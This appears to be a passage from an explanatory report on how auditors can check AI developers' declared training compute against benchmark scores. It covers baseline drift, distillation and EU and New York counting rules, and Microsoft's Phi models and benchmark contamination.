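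The MMLU-Pro figures are easier to reconcile. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute near a score of 50%. At that slope, Li's ten points a year correspond to an r of about 3, close to the 3.5 from Mertens and colleagues. On MATH Level 5, they found a total gain of 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year, compared with a total of 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Each benchmark therefore needs its own rate, and the rate for an index that combines many benchmarks depends on the mix.

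### The cost of a stale baseline

Suppose an auditor fits a baseline and then uses it t months later without updating it. An average honest model will show an excess of

excess = r^(t/12)

After six months, this is the square root of r. The table assumes that honest models have a spread of 0.4 in log₁₀ compute and that the flag limit is 6.3, as in the earlier example. With a fresh baseline, the auditor would flag about 5 of 200 honest models.

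| r | Average excess after 6 months | Average excess after 12 months | Honest models flagged after 6 months, out of 200 | Months until the average honest model reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 16 | 62 | 8 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 60 | 118 | 5 |

In the last two rows, typical models improve as fast as the record-holders, which is unlikely. But even at the slowest rate, the number of false flags triples in half a year.

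Heron's excess of 10 shrinks if the models it was compared with are on average six months older. Dividing by the drift over those six months leaves an excess of 5.8 at a rate of 3 per year and 4.1 at a rate of 6, neither of which exceeds 6.3. At a rate of 16, the excess is only 2.5, which makes Heron an ordinary model for its date.

An auditor can correct for drift in this way, but assuming too high a rate can hide under-declared compute. Suppose the true rate is 3 per year and a developer declares a tenth of its compute. Against a six-month-old baseline, its model will typically show an excess of 17. Correcting at the true rate brings this back to 10, and the developer is caught. An auditor who assumes a rate of 16 divides by 4 and gets 4.3, which is under the limit.

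The uncertainty in r also widens the spread. If that uncertainty is normally distributed, Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.55 in log₁₀ compute per year. For a six-month-old baseline this is 0.27, which increases the spread from 0.4 to 0.48 when added in quadrature. The two-standard-deviation limit then rises from a factor of 6.3 to 9.3. For a year-old baseline the limit is about 22, so tenfold under-reporting would usually go unnoticed.

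It helps to correct for the baseline's age in units of capability before converting to compute. The earlier surplus of 0.3 on the Rosetta scale implied an excess of 4.5 with the Llama 2 slope and 12 with the Llama 3.1 slope. If the baseline is six months old, the auditor should first subtract half a year's rise in b, using the value Ho and colleagues found with the same slope, which is 0.13 for Llama 2 and 0.20 for Llama 3.1. The remaining surpluses of 0.17 and 0.10 both imply an excess of about 2.3. The errors nearly cancel because a low slope exaggerates both the excess and the rise in b. They cancel less for larger surpluses. After the same correction, a surplus of 0.5 implies an excess of 6 with the Llama 2 slope and 12 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

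Using only recent models avoids most of the correction, but few of them have known compute. If the auditor can wait, models released in the months after the one under test are just as useful as those released before. A baseline centred on the tested model's release date needs almost no correction for drift, provided that progress was steady over the period it covers.

### When one company speeds up

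All of these corrections assume that developers improve at roughly the same pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is evidence that at least one developer is now improving faster than its past trend. METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

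According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. A compute audit would flag this pattern of capability rising faster than training compute.

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If an honest developer speeds up to 1.9 times that pace without growing its compute any faster, it gains roughly an extra 0.25 units in six months. With the average k of 0.168, this multiplies its compute excess by roughly 4.4, even if the auditor has corrected the baseline for ordinary drift. After about seven and a half months, the factor passes 6.3.

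The acceleration may be smaller. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, and the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.9 after six months. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Wrongly flagging Anthropic's flagship models would have little legal effect, because they are clearly over the threshold. A smaller model that benefits from the same research is a harder case, since its true compute could be below the threshold while its scores suggest otherwise. Anthropic could answer a flag by showing what had improved, and a regulator would need to see the evidence in confidence to check that answer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence of this kind that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other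 developers.

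## Can distillation make a small training run look like a large one?

Yes, and the developer can do this without declaring a false compute figure. Better methods, like those behind Anthropic's recent acceleration, reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Distillation instead relies on compute already used to train another model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer can make use of a teacher's probabilities, its written answers, or its judgement of other answers.

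Matching probabilities changes what the student trains towards. In ordinary training, a model predicts each next token of a text, and its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. From the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it learns only that "Canberra" should have been more likely. A student that matches probabilities learns from the teacher's whole prediction:

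loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the probability the teacher gives it and q(a) is the student's. The teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and "Tuesday" almost nothing, so the student also learns which wrong answers are reasonable. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for every token of the training text. Anyone who built the teacher or can download its weights can calculate them, but a paid service usually returns only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

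Training on written answers requires only ordinary paid access to the teacher model. The developer sends the teacher prompts, collects the replies, and trains the student on them as if people had written them. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student learns to reason in the same way, though some services hide or summarize that reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this approach's popularity largely to the fact that many powerful models, such as GPT-4, are proprietary (*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*).

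A lab also needs only paid access to another model to use it as a grader. Erben and colleagues describe how Ai2 did this to make the pairs of better and worse answers for Tülu 405B. Ai2 gave a set of prompts to its own partly trained model and to a pool of outside models, and a capable model such as GPT-4o scored the answers for usefulness. Some answers in the pairs came from the outside models, so Tülu learned from their writing as well as from the grader's scores. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of this kind, drew on 17 models. Many of them are closed, so outsiders can't add up the compute behind the dataset.

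### How little of the teacher's compute reaches the declaration

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a study from the computer maker Lenovo, split the cost of distillation into two parts:

C = 6 × N_S × D + 2 × N_T × D

Here D is the number of tokens the teacher generates, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and N_T is the number in the teacher. The teacher only runs forward passes, so its coefficient is 2. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is 6 × N_T × D_T for a teacher trained on D_T tokens.

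Generating D tokens therefore takes D / (3 × D_T) times as much compute as training the teacher on D_T tokens. A teacher trained on 20 trillion tokens would have to generate 60 trillion to use as much compute as its training did.

Suppose Heron, with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, learned from a teacher with 500 billion active parameters that was trained on the same number of tokens. Training the teacher took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount that Heron's score implies. Heron's total training compute depends on how it learned from the teacher.

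| How Heron learns from the teacher | Heron's own training | Running the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 6 × 10^24 | 0 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Trains on 100 billion tokens of the teacher's answers | 6.03 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 6.13 × 10^24 |
| The same, but the developer keeps only one answer in ten | 6.03 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Matches the teacher's probabilities on all 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

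With 100 billion tokens of written answers, Heron's total rises by only 2%. That increase is 10^23 FLOP, or 1/600 of the 6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. Matching the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training takes far more compute, because the teacher has to process every token that Heron trains on. That processing alone would take more than three times Heron's own compute.

This arithmetic covers only the compute used for distillation. How much the student improves depends on whether it learns from the teacher's probabilities or its written reasoning.

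### When matching probabilities beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues ran a large controlled study of probability matching at Apple (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025). They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The teacher and student saw different parts of the text, and the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, not the actual next token. The researchers varied the size and training length of both models and fitted a formula that predicts a student's test loss to within about 1%.

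In this formula, the teacher affects the student only through the teacher's test loss. A large teacher with little training and a small teacher with a lot of training produce equally good students if their test losses are the same.

If a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary training catches up. That amount grows with the size of the student. The best distillation recipes were up to three times as efficient as the best ordinary training. A threefold excess is below the flag limit of 6.3 from the earlier example, so this kind of distillation would rarely cause a flag on its own. However, the evidence comes from models much smaller than Heron and concerns test loss, which is only loosely related to benchmark scores.

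If the teacher's training counts towards the budget, the result changes: ordinary training always gives a better student of a given size, at least when the teacher is used for only one student. Distillation therefore saves compute overall only if the teacher has other uses. For an auditor, this means that a student's excess capability mostly reflects compute that somebody spent on the teacher.

A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because a much stronger model's predictions can be too hard for the student to imitate. Busbridge and colleagues observed this effect, called the *capacity gap*. Zhang, Li and their co-workers had earlier found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the size of the student, using models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. They then trained 3-billion-parameter students from two Llama 2 models. The student scored 28.5% on MMLU with the 7-billion-parameter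 teacher and 26.8% with the 13-billion-parameter one. These scores are weak evidence, because guessing gives about 25%. Each student was also made by cutting parts out of its teacher, so the larger teacher's student may have scored lower because more was removed.

If the 2.5 rule held everywhere, a small student would gain little from a much larger teacher, which would limit how large a run it could imitate. But Zhang, Li and their co-workers suggest that the size gap may matter less when the student sees only the teacher's text, which is simpler to imitate than a full set of probabilities. DeepSeek's distilled models support this.

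### What written reasoning can do

DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write about 800,000 answers, roughly 600,000 of them with step-by-step reasoning, and trained several smaller open models on these answers. Wani and colleagues tested three pairs of models before and after distillation. The last pair used a later version of R1, R1-0528, as the teacher.

| Model | Compute | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
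|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | 30.4% | 10% |
| The same after distillation | adds 8.3 × 10^20 | 49% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6 × 10^24 | 46.7% | 22.5% |
| The same after distillation | adds 1.1 × 10^21 | 65.2% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 62% | 76% |
| The same after distillation | adds 8.5 × 10^20 | 61.1% | 86% |

Distillation raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's GPQA score by 18.5 points while adding about 0.02% to its training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, a gain that large would suggest 35 times the compute. A smaller distilled Llama model used a fiftieth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but came close to it on GPQA (49% against 50.7%) and scored more than twice as high on AIME.

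But the Llama models had no reasoning training before distillation, and reasoning training produces a similar jump without an outside teacher. The excess also depends on the baseline. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA with about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the 70-billion-parameter student used slightly more compute than its teacher and scored lower. An auditor comparing the two would see no excess. R1 is a demanding comparison because DeepSeek uses compute more efficiently than most developers, but any baseline of reasoning models would shrink the student's excess.

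The Qwen pair fits this pattern. Qwen3-8B could already reason well, and distillation improved only its AIME score, leaving its GPQA score almost unchanged.

### Is the distilled 8B model 60,000 times as efficient?

Wani and colleagues emphasize that AIME result most. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 86%, while Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B scored 85.7% and, by their count, needed nearly 60,000 times more training compute.

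The ratio compares the whole pre-training run of one model with the last stage of training of the other. DeepSeek started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained on 36 trillion tokens. That pre-training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as the distillation. Wani and colleagues list this figure for Qwen3-8B but leave it out of the distilled model's total. Including it reduces the ratio from 60,000 to 29.

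They also count all 235 billion parameters of the larger model. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, and the 6ND formula should use only its 22 billion active parameters. The corrected ratio is about 2.7.

| Compute counted for the 8B model | FLOP | Qwen3-235B's multiple, all parameters | Qwen3-235B's multiple, active parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 8.5 × 10^20 | 60,000 | 5,600 |
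| Plus its own pre-training | 1.73 × 10^24 | 29 | 2.7 |
| Plus the teacher's training | 6.9 × 10^24 | 7.3 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the 8B model and its teacher together took more compute than Qwen3-235B. This matches Busbridge and colleagues' finding that distillation's advantage disappears once the teacher's training compute is included.

The compute for the distillation step is also a rough estimate. Wani and colleagues assume 750 tokens per answer, which is short for a reasoning model. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, the step would take less than 1% as much compute as Qwen3-8B's pre-training, so the ratio of 2.7 would barely change.

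There is also reason to doubt that the two models perform equally well. Wani and colleagues ran the 8B model themselves but took Qwen3-235B's score from published sources. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so Qwen3-8B's 10-point gain amounts to three questions, and a difference of 0.3 points is meaningless. On GPQA, the larger model was clearly ahead, 71.1% to 61.1%.

The result is still relevant to an audit. On AIME alone, a model trained with 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP looked like one trained with 4.75 × 10^24, a ratio of 2.7. If an auditor accepted the distillation step as the model's full training compute, the ratio would be in the thousands, almost entirely because the pre-training run was missing.

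### Which compute the law counts

Erben and colleagues separate three uses of compute that a developer training on synthetic data could in principle count: training the model that writes the data, running that model to write it, and training the new model on the result. They would leave out the first two for reusable data, partly because an auditor often can't tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it, and partly because the compute per useful answer depends on how many answers the developer throws away.

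They treat probabilities differently and would count the compute used to run a teacher that supplies them, because they consider such signals specific to one training run. This is hard to defend in general, since Busbridge and colleagues analyse a scenario in which a developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students.

The EU's counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, the Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities when they check the model against the 10^25 threshold. If the model trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the provider must count the compute used to generate that data, including discarded answers. For example, if a teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer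 keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The rule that Technology's Legal Edge reported does count the original model's compute, but it decides only whether a distilled variant is a general-purpose model.

Under these rules, a Heron that trained on 100 billion tokens of private synthetic answers should be declared at 6.13 × 10^24 FLOP. Leaving out the compute the teacher used to generate those answers would make little difference, since the Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. This helps a developer that buys answers from a competitor, because it usually doesn't know how many parameters the competitor's model has and can't calculate how much compute the model takes to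 run.

The fully probability-matched Heron would be far over the threshold at 2.6 × 10^25. The Commission doesn't mention probabilities, but its general rule appears to cover the compute used to produce them. Even with a teacher only 2.5 times Heron's size, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. A developer who wants to stay under the threshold therefore has a reason to train on written answers instead, and publishing the dataset would apparently remove the compute used to write them from the count.

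A provider that starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to train them. If DeepSeek were assessed as the provider of its distilled Qwen model, the total would be 1.73 × 10^24, not the 8.5 × 10^20 used for distillation. But according to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's distillation step was about 700 times too small for that.

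New York briefly had a law that named distillation. The state's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them. According to Skadden's law-firm summary, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the act defined distillation as using a larger model "or its output" to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This would have covered student models trained on written answers, which a definition limited to the larger model's output probabilities would have missed.

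The clause applied only if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. At the price cited by Erben and colleagues, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Heron on 100 billion tokens of the teacher's answers would take about a fiftieth of that compute, and distilling the Qwen model would cost around $600. The only clause written with distillation in mind would therefore have missed the cheap forms of distillation that produce the largest excesses.

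The state dropped the clause anyway, along with the $100 million condition, in an amendment signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), also a law-firm summary. The new definition, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's almost word for word. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations but does not mention a teacher model.

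### Has the developer declared falsely?

Distillation usually can't make a small training run look like a large one. If Heron's developer trained it on another model's answers and declared 6.13 × 10^24 FLOP, the declaration would be correct under the EU rules, even if Heron scored like a model trained with ten times the compute. The developer was never required to declare the compute used to train the other model, so that compute is not hidden. Distilling a competitor's model may break the competitor's terms of use, but that does not make the compute figure wrong.

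The developer's compute declaration would be false if it omitted the pre-training of the weights it started from, or the compute used to run a teacher over trillions of tokens. An outsider could not detect either omission from benchmark scores, because a model distilled from a strong teacher can also score higher than its declared compute would predict when the declaration is accurate.

The rules give the most latitude to a company that owns both the teacher and the student. It could train a teacher with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for internal use, and release only a student with a declared training compute of 6.13 × 10^24 FLOP. The company would have paid for all the compute behind the student's scores, yet the declared figure would be accurate and below the threshold. The Commission could act only on the student's capabilities.

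## Do Microsoft's Phi models show that better data can replace compute?

Microsoft's Phi models only partly show that better data can replace compute. These small language models, released since 2023, score like much larger ones, and Microsoft credits the quality of their training data. But OpenAI's models wrote or selected much of that data, so Phi's results reflect both careful curation and distillation. Training on exam-style questions also seems to account for some of the advantage.

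### From textbook exercises to Phi-4

The first Phi model, Phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes Python code. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its training data as 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a paper on program repair, reports 29.3% for CodeGen-Mono, which has 16.1 billion parameters and was trained on 577 billion tokens, and 35.9% for Google's PaLM-Coder, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens.

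For Phi-1's 7 billion training tokens, the 6ND formula gives 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP. But Microsoft trained it for four days on eight A100 chips, which at 40% utilisation comes to about 3.4 × 10^20, so the model probably went through its data about six times. Even on the higher figure, CodeGen-Mono took 160 times as much compute and PaLM-Coder more than 7,000 times. The comparison is biased towards Phi-1, because Microsoft finished its training on coding exercises, which also make up HumanEval.

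Phi-1.5 kept the same design. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Microsoft added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, generated from 20,000 chosen topics, to teach common sense and general knowledge. This made about 21 billion of its 27 billion training tokens synthetic. Phi-2 doubled the size to 2.7 billion parameters. *Small but Significant* (2025) reports that Phi-2 beat Llama 2-70B at coding and roughly matched it at mathematics, with a twenty-fifth of the parameters.

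Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) explains how Microsoft made its synthetic data. The team began with human-written passages and questions. To find questions of useful difficulty, they had a model answer each one several times. They discarded a question as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or badly worded if the answers were entirely inconsistent. Models then rewrote the source material as exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, criticised their own drafts and revised them. The team also ran the generated code against tests.

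Synthetic text made up 40% of Phi-4's pre-training tokens, and model-written rewrites of web pages made up another 15%. Filtered web text supplied 15%, code (some of it synthetic) 20%, and books, papers and similar sources 10%. The synthetic text contained only about 290 billion distinct tokens, so Phi-4 was trained on it nearly 14 times.

### Phi-4's compute excess

Microsoft pre-trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, including repeats, so the formula gives

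6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

A short extra phase that lets the model handle longer text adds about 2.5%. Counting only the distinct tokens, about 3.3 trillion, would give a third of the right figure.

The training hardware allows a rough check of the 8.4 × 10^23 figure. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that Phi-4's training took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, those chips could have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so the figure implies 24% utilisation. Utilisation is usually 30% to 50%, which would give 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The gap is large enough to ask the developer about, but too small to explain Phi-4's scores.

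Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released about three months earlier, is a natural comparison. It scored within a point of Phi-4 on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH, and took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Measured against this one model, Phi-4's compute excess is 9.3.

Other benchmarks give very different estimates. Abdin and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B, which is the same size as Phi-4. If Alibaba trained it on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 72B model, its training took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For each benchmark, a line through the two Qwen models' scores, with compute on a log scale, gives the compute implied by Phi-4's score. Two models are a small baseline, but they probably share a recipe, and Microsoft tested them in the same way as Phi-4.

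| Benchmark | What it tests | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Phi-4's compute excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 63 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 82.6 | 72.1 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge, harder | 70.4 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 73.0 | 11 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 75.6 | 80.0 | 74.6 | 11 |
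| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 84.8 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 8 |
| ArenaHard | Difficult user requests | 75.4 | 70.2 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 5 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's private questions | 56.2 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 4 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in many languages | 80.6 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 90.4 | 2 |
| LiveBench | Regularly renewed questions | 47.6 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 2 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.0 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 39.4 | 0.8 |
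| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 63.0 | 78.7 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval+ | HumanEval with stricter checks | 82.8 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 88.0 | none |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 75.5 | 85.5 | 76.7 | 80.9 | none |

The last two rows have no value because the larger Qwen model scored lower than the smaller one. The GPQA figure is an extrapolation well beyond both models. Applying Epoch AI's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute from Qwen2.5-72B's score gives 36 instead.

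Phi-4 looks weaker on SimpleQA than its declared compute would suggest. Abdin and colleagues say the score is misleading because they trained the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and the benchmark's formula gives little credit for declining. The base model scored higher than Qwen2.5-14B. But they also concede that Phi-4's size limits how many facts it can hold, and a change in scoring could not explain the gap between its score and GPT-4o's 39.4.

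### Does curated data teach more per token?

Synthetic text might plausibly replace compute because its reasoning is easier for a model to follow. A person's written solution to a mathematics problem may start with the final answer, which a model predicting one token at a time cannot yet work out. In text that a model generated, each token was predictable from the ones before it.

Microsoft's experiments support this on reasoning tests. In one, the team trained pairs of models on the same number of tokens, repeating the synthetic data 4 times in one run and 12 times in the other and filling the rest with fresh web text. The 12-repeat models scored higher on MMLU. In another, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data beat Phi-3-medium, Phi-4's similarly sized predecessor, by 12 points on HumanEval and 5 on MATH. But it scored 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general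 knowledge.

The mixture of data had a smaller effect. In short runs of a trillion tokens, the team varied the proportions of synthetic text, rewrites and filtered web text that made up three-quarters of the training data. An equal split scored 2.2 points below the final recipe on average, and using only synthetic text for that portion scored 0.8 above it. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that three-point range is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 1.8. All of these mixtures contained carefully filtered data, so the experiment doesn't measure the full benefit of curation, but the range is far too small to explain an excess of 9.

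Abdin and colleagues also found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones. This is the best evidence in their report that the result came partly from data selection, and not only from a stronger model's writing.

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a later model from another Microsoft group, Microsoft AI, pre-trained with no synthetic data and no distillation from other companies' models. Pre-training its roughly 35 billion active parameters on 33.6 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as pre-training Phi-4. The group did use language models to filter documents, but only to keep or remove existing text. The group ranks the model among the strongest of similar size, a more modest claim than Microsoft makes for Phi. This fits the idea that Phi's advantage came partly from its teacher models, though one model built with different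 aims is weak evidence.

The group also found that the benefits of a data mixture can disappear as models grow. At 5 billion active parameters, a model trained on a mixture heavy in science and mathematics predicted held-out science text better than one trained on a mixture heavy in code. At 23 billion, the science-heavy mixture led early in training but fell behind about halfway through. The researchers suspect the cause was two high-quality but repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Phi-4's synthetic data is also high in quality and heavily repeated, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a gain seen at 14 billion parameters would carry over to a model of Heron's size.

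### How much came from OpenAI's models?

Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. They argue that Phi-4 goes beyond distillation because it outscores its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1 to 50.6) and MATH (80.4 to 74.6). GPT-4o scored higher on the other eleven benchmarks.

A student model can outperform its teacher even if it got most of its skill from that teacher. Phi-1, for example, scored higher on HumanEval than GPT-3.5, which scored 47% and had written Phi-1's exercises. Majority voting is one way to give a student better data than its teacher produces in one attempt. If a teacher answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer among nine attempts is correct at least 73% of the time. Microsoft used majority votes in this way to replace unreliable solutions in its question sets. Running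 code against tests has a similar effect.

Phi-4's lead on GPQA also appeared late. After pre-training and a first round of fine-tuning, it scored 47.3, below GPT-4o. Microsoft then ran two rounds of direct preference optimisation. The first used pivotal token search, which takes a question with a known answer, samples many completions from different points in a solution, and finds single tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. The model then learns to prefer the helpful tokens. This round relied on known answers rather than the teacher model's judgement, and it raised the score to 53.6. In the second round, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers written by Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which raised the score to 56.1.

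These late gains account for much of the compute excess. On the Qwen baseline, the excess rose during preference optimisation from about 6 to 63 on GPQA, from 3 to 11 on MATH and from 1.3 to 11 on MMLU-Pro. The earlier figures slightly understate Phi-4's excess, because the Qwen models had already been through their full post-training. But anyone who argues that better pre-training data replaced compute has to explain why so much of the advantage was missing at the end of pre-training.

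Running the teacher could also add noticeably to the declared figure, since the EU rules count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic datasets at about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would need 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate that many tokens, a fifth of Phi-4's pre-training compute. If Microsoft kept one draft in ten, the teacher would have needed 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice Phi-4's pre-training compute.

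Phi-4-reasoning is an undisputed case of distillation. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4-Reasoning Small Language Models to Rival OpenAI’s o3-Mini* reports that Microsoft fine-tuned it on demonstrations from OpenAI's o3-mini, and that the most capable model in the new group matched o3-mini on at least one benchmark. According to VentureBeat, fine-tuning the strongest version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, used 16 billion tokens and was followed by reinforcement learning on about 6,400 mathematics problems. The fine-tuning comes to 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the compute used to pre-train Phi-4.

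In March 2026 Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which also reads images. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft says the model matches systems many times its size with a fraction of the compute and data. But Microsoft built it from Phi-4 Reasoning and an existing image model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026), so a full count of its compute and data has to include Phi-4's pre-training.

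### Did the models already know the questions?

Training on model-written exercises carries a particular risk of contamination, because the exercises can end up resembling the benchmarks. To measure the effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) wrote GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. GSM1k has 1,205 new problems, all written by people without help from language models.

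The team at Scale AI, a data company, matched the new problems to the old ones by number of steps and answer size. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was not harder. A model that scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K has probably benefited from some familiarity with GSM8K.

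| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, in points | Drop with a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (long context) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (long context) | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3-8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
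| Llama 2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

All six Phi models did worse on the new problems, by 3.8 points on average. With the other prompt, most of them still did worse, but the average drop was 2.3 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The leading commercial models' scores dropped little or not at all.

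Familiarity with the test problems affects Phi-2's ranking but doesn't explain all of its skill. Phi-2, which has a twenty-fifth as many parameters as Llama 2-70B, scored slightly higher than that model on GSM8K and four points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. It solved twice as many of the new problems as Llama 2-13B, which solved 24.6%.

Leaked questions are probably only part of the cause. A model that had memorised GSM8K should assign unusually high probability to the text of the questions. Zhang, Da and their co-workers found that models that did so tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Scores could also be inflated without any test questions in the training data. The researchers suggest that some developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it.

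The study predates Phi-4, for which Microsoft improved its filtering. The new filter removes training text that shares distinctive runs of 13 or 7 words with any of twenty benchmarks. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that rephrased questions can get past it, which is a significant limitation because much of the training data is rewritten material. Microsoft AI also calls its own filters imperfect and relies on private tests for that reason.

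As a check, Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, which took place after they had collected the training data. All three final release candidates averaged more than 89 points out of 150, and Phi-4 outscored much larger commercial models. This is good evidence that Phi-4's MATH score is genuine, at least for competition mathematics.

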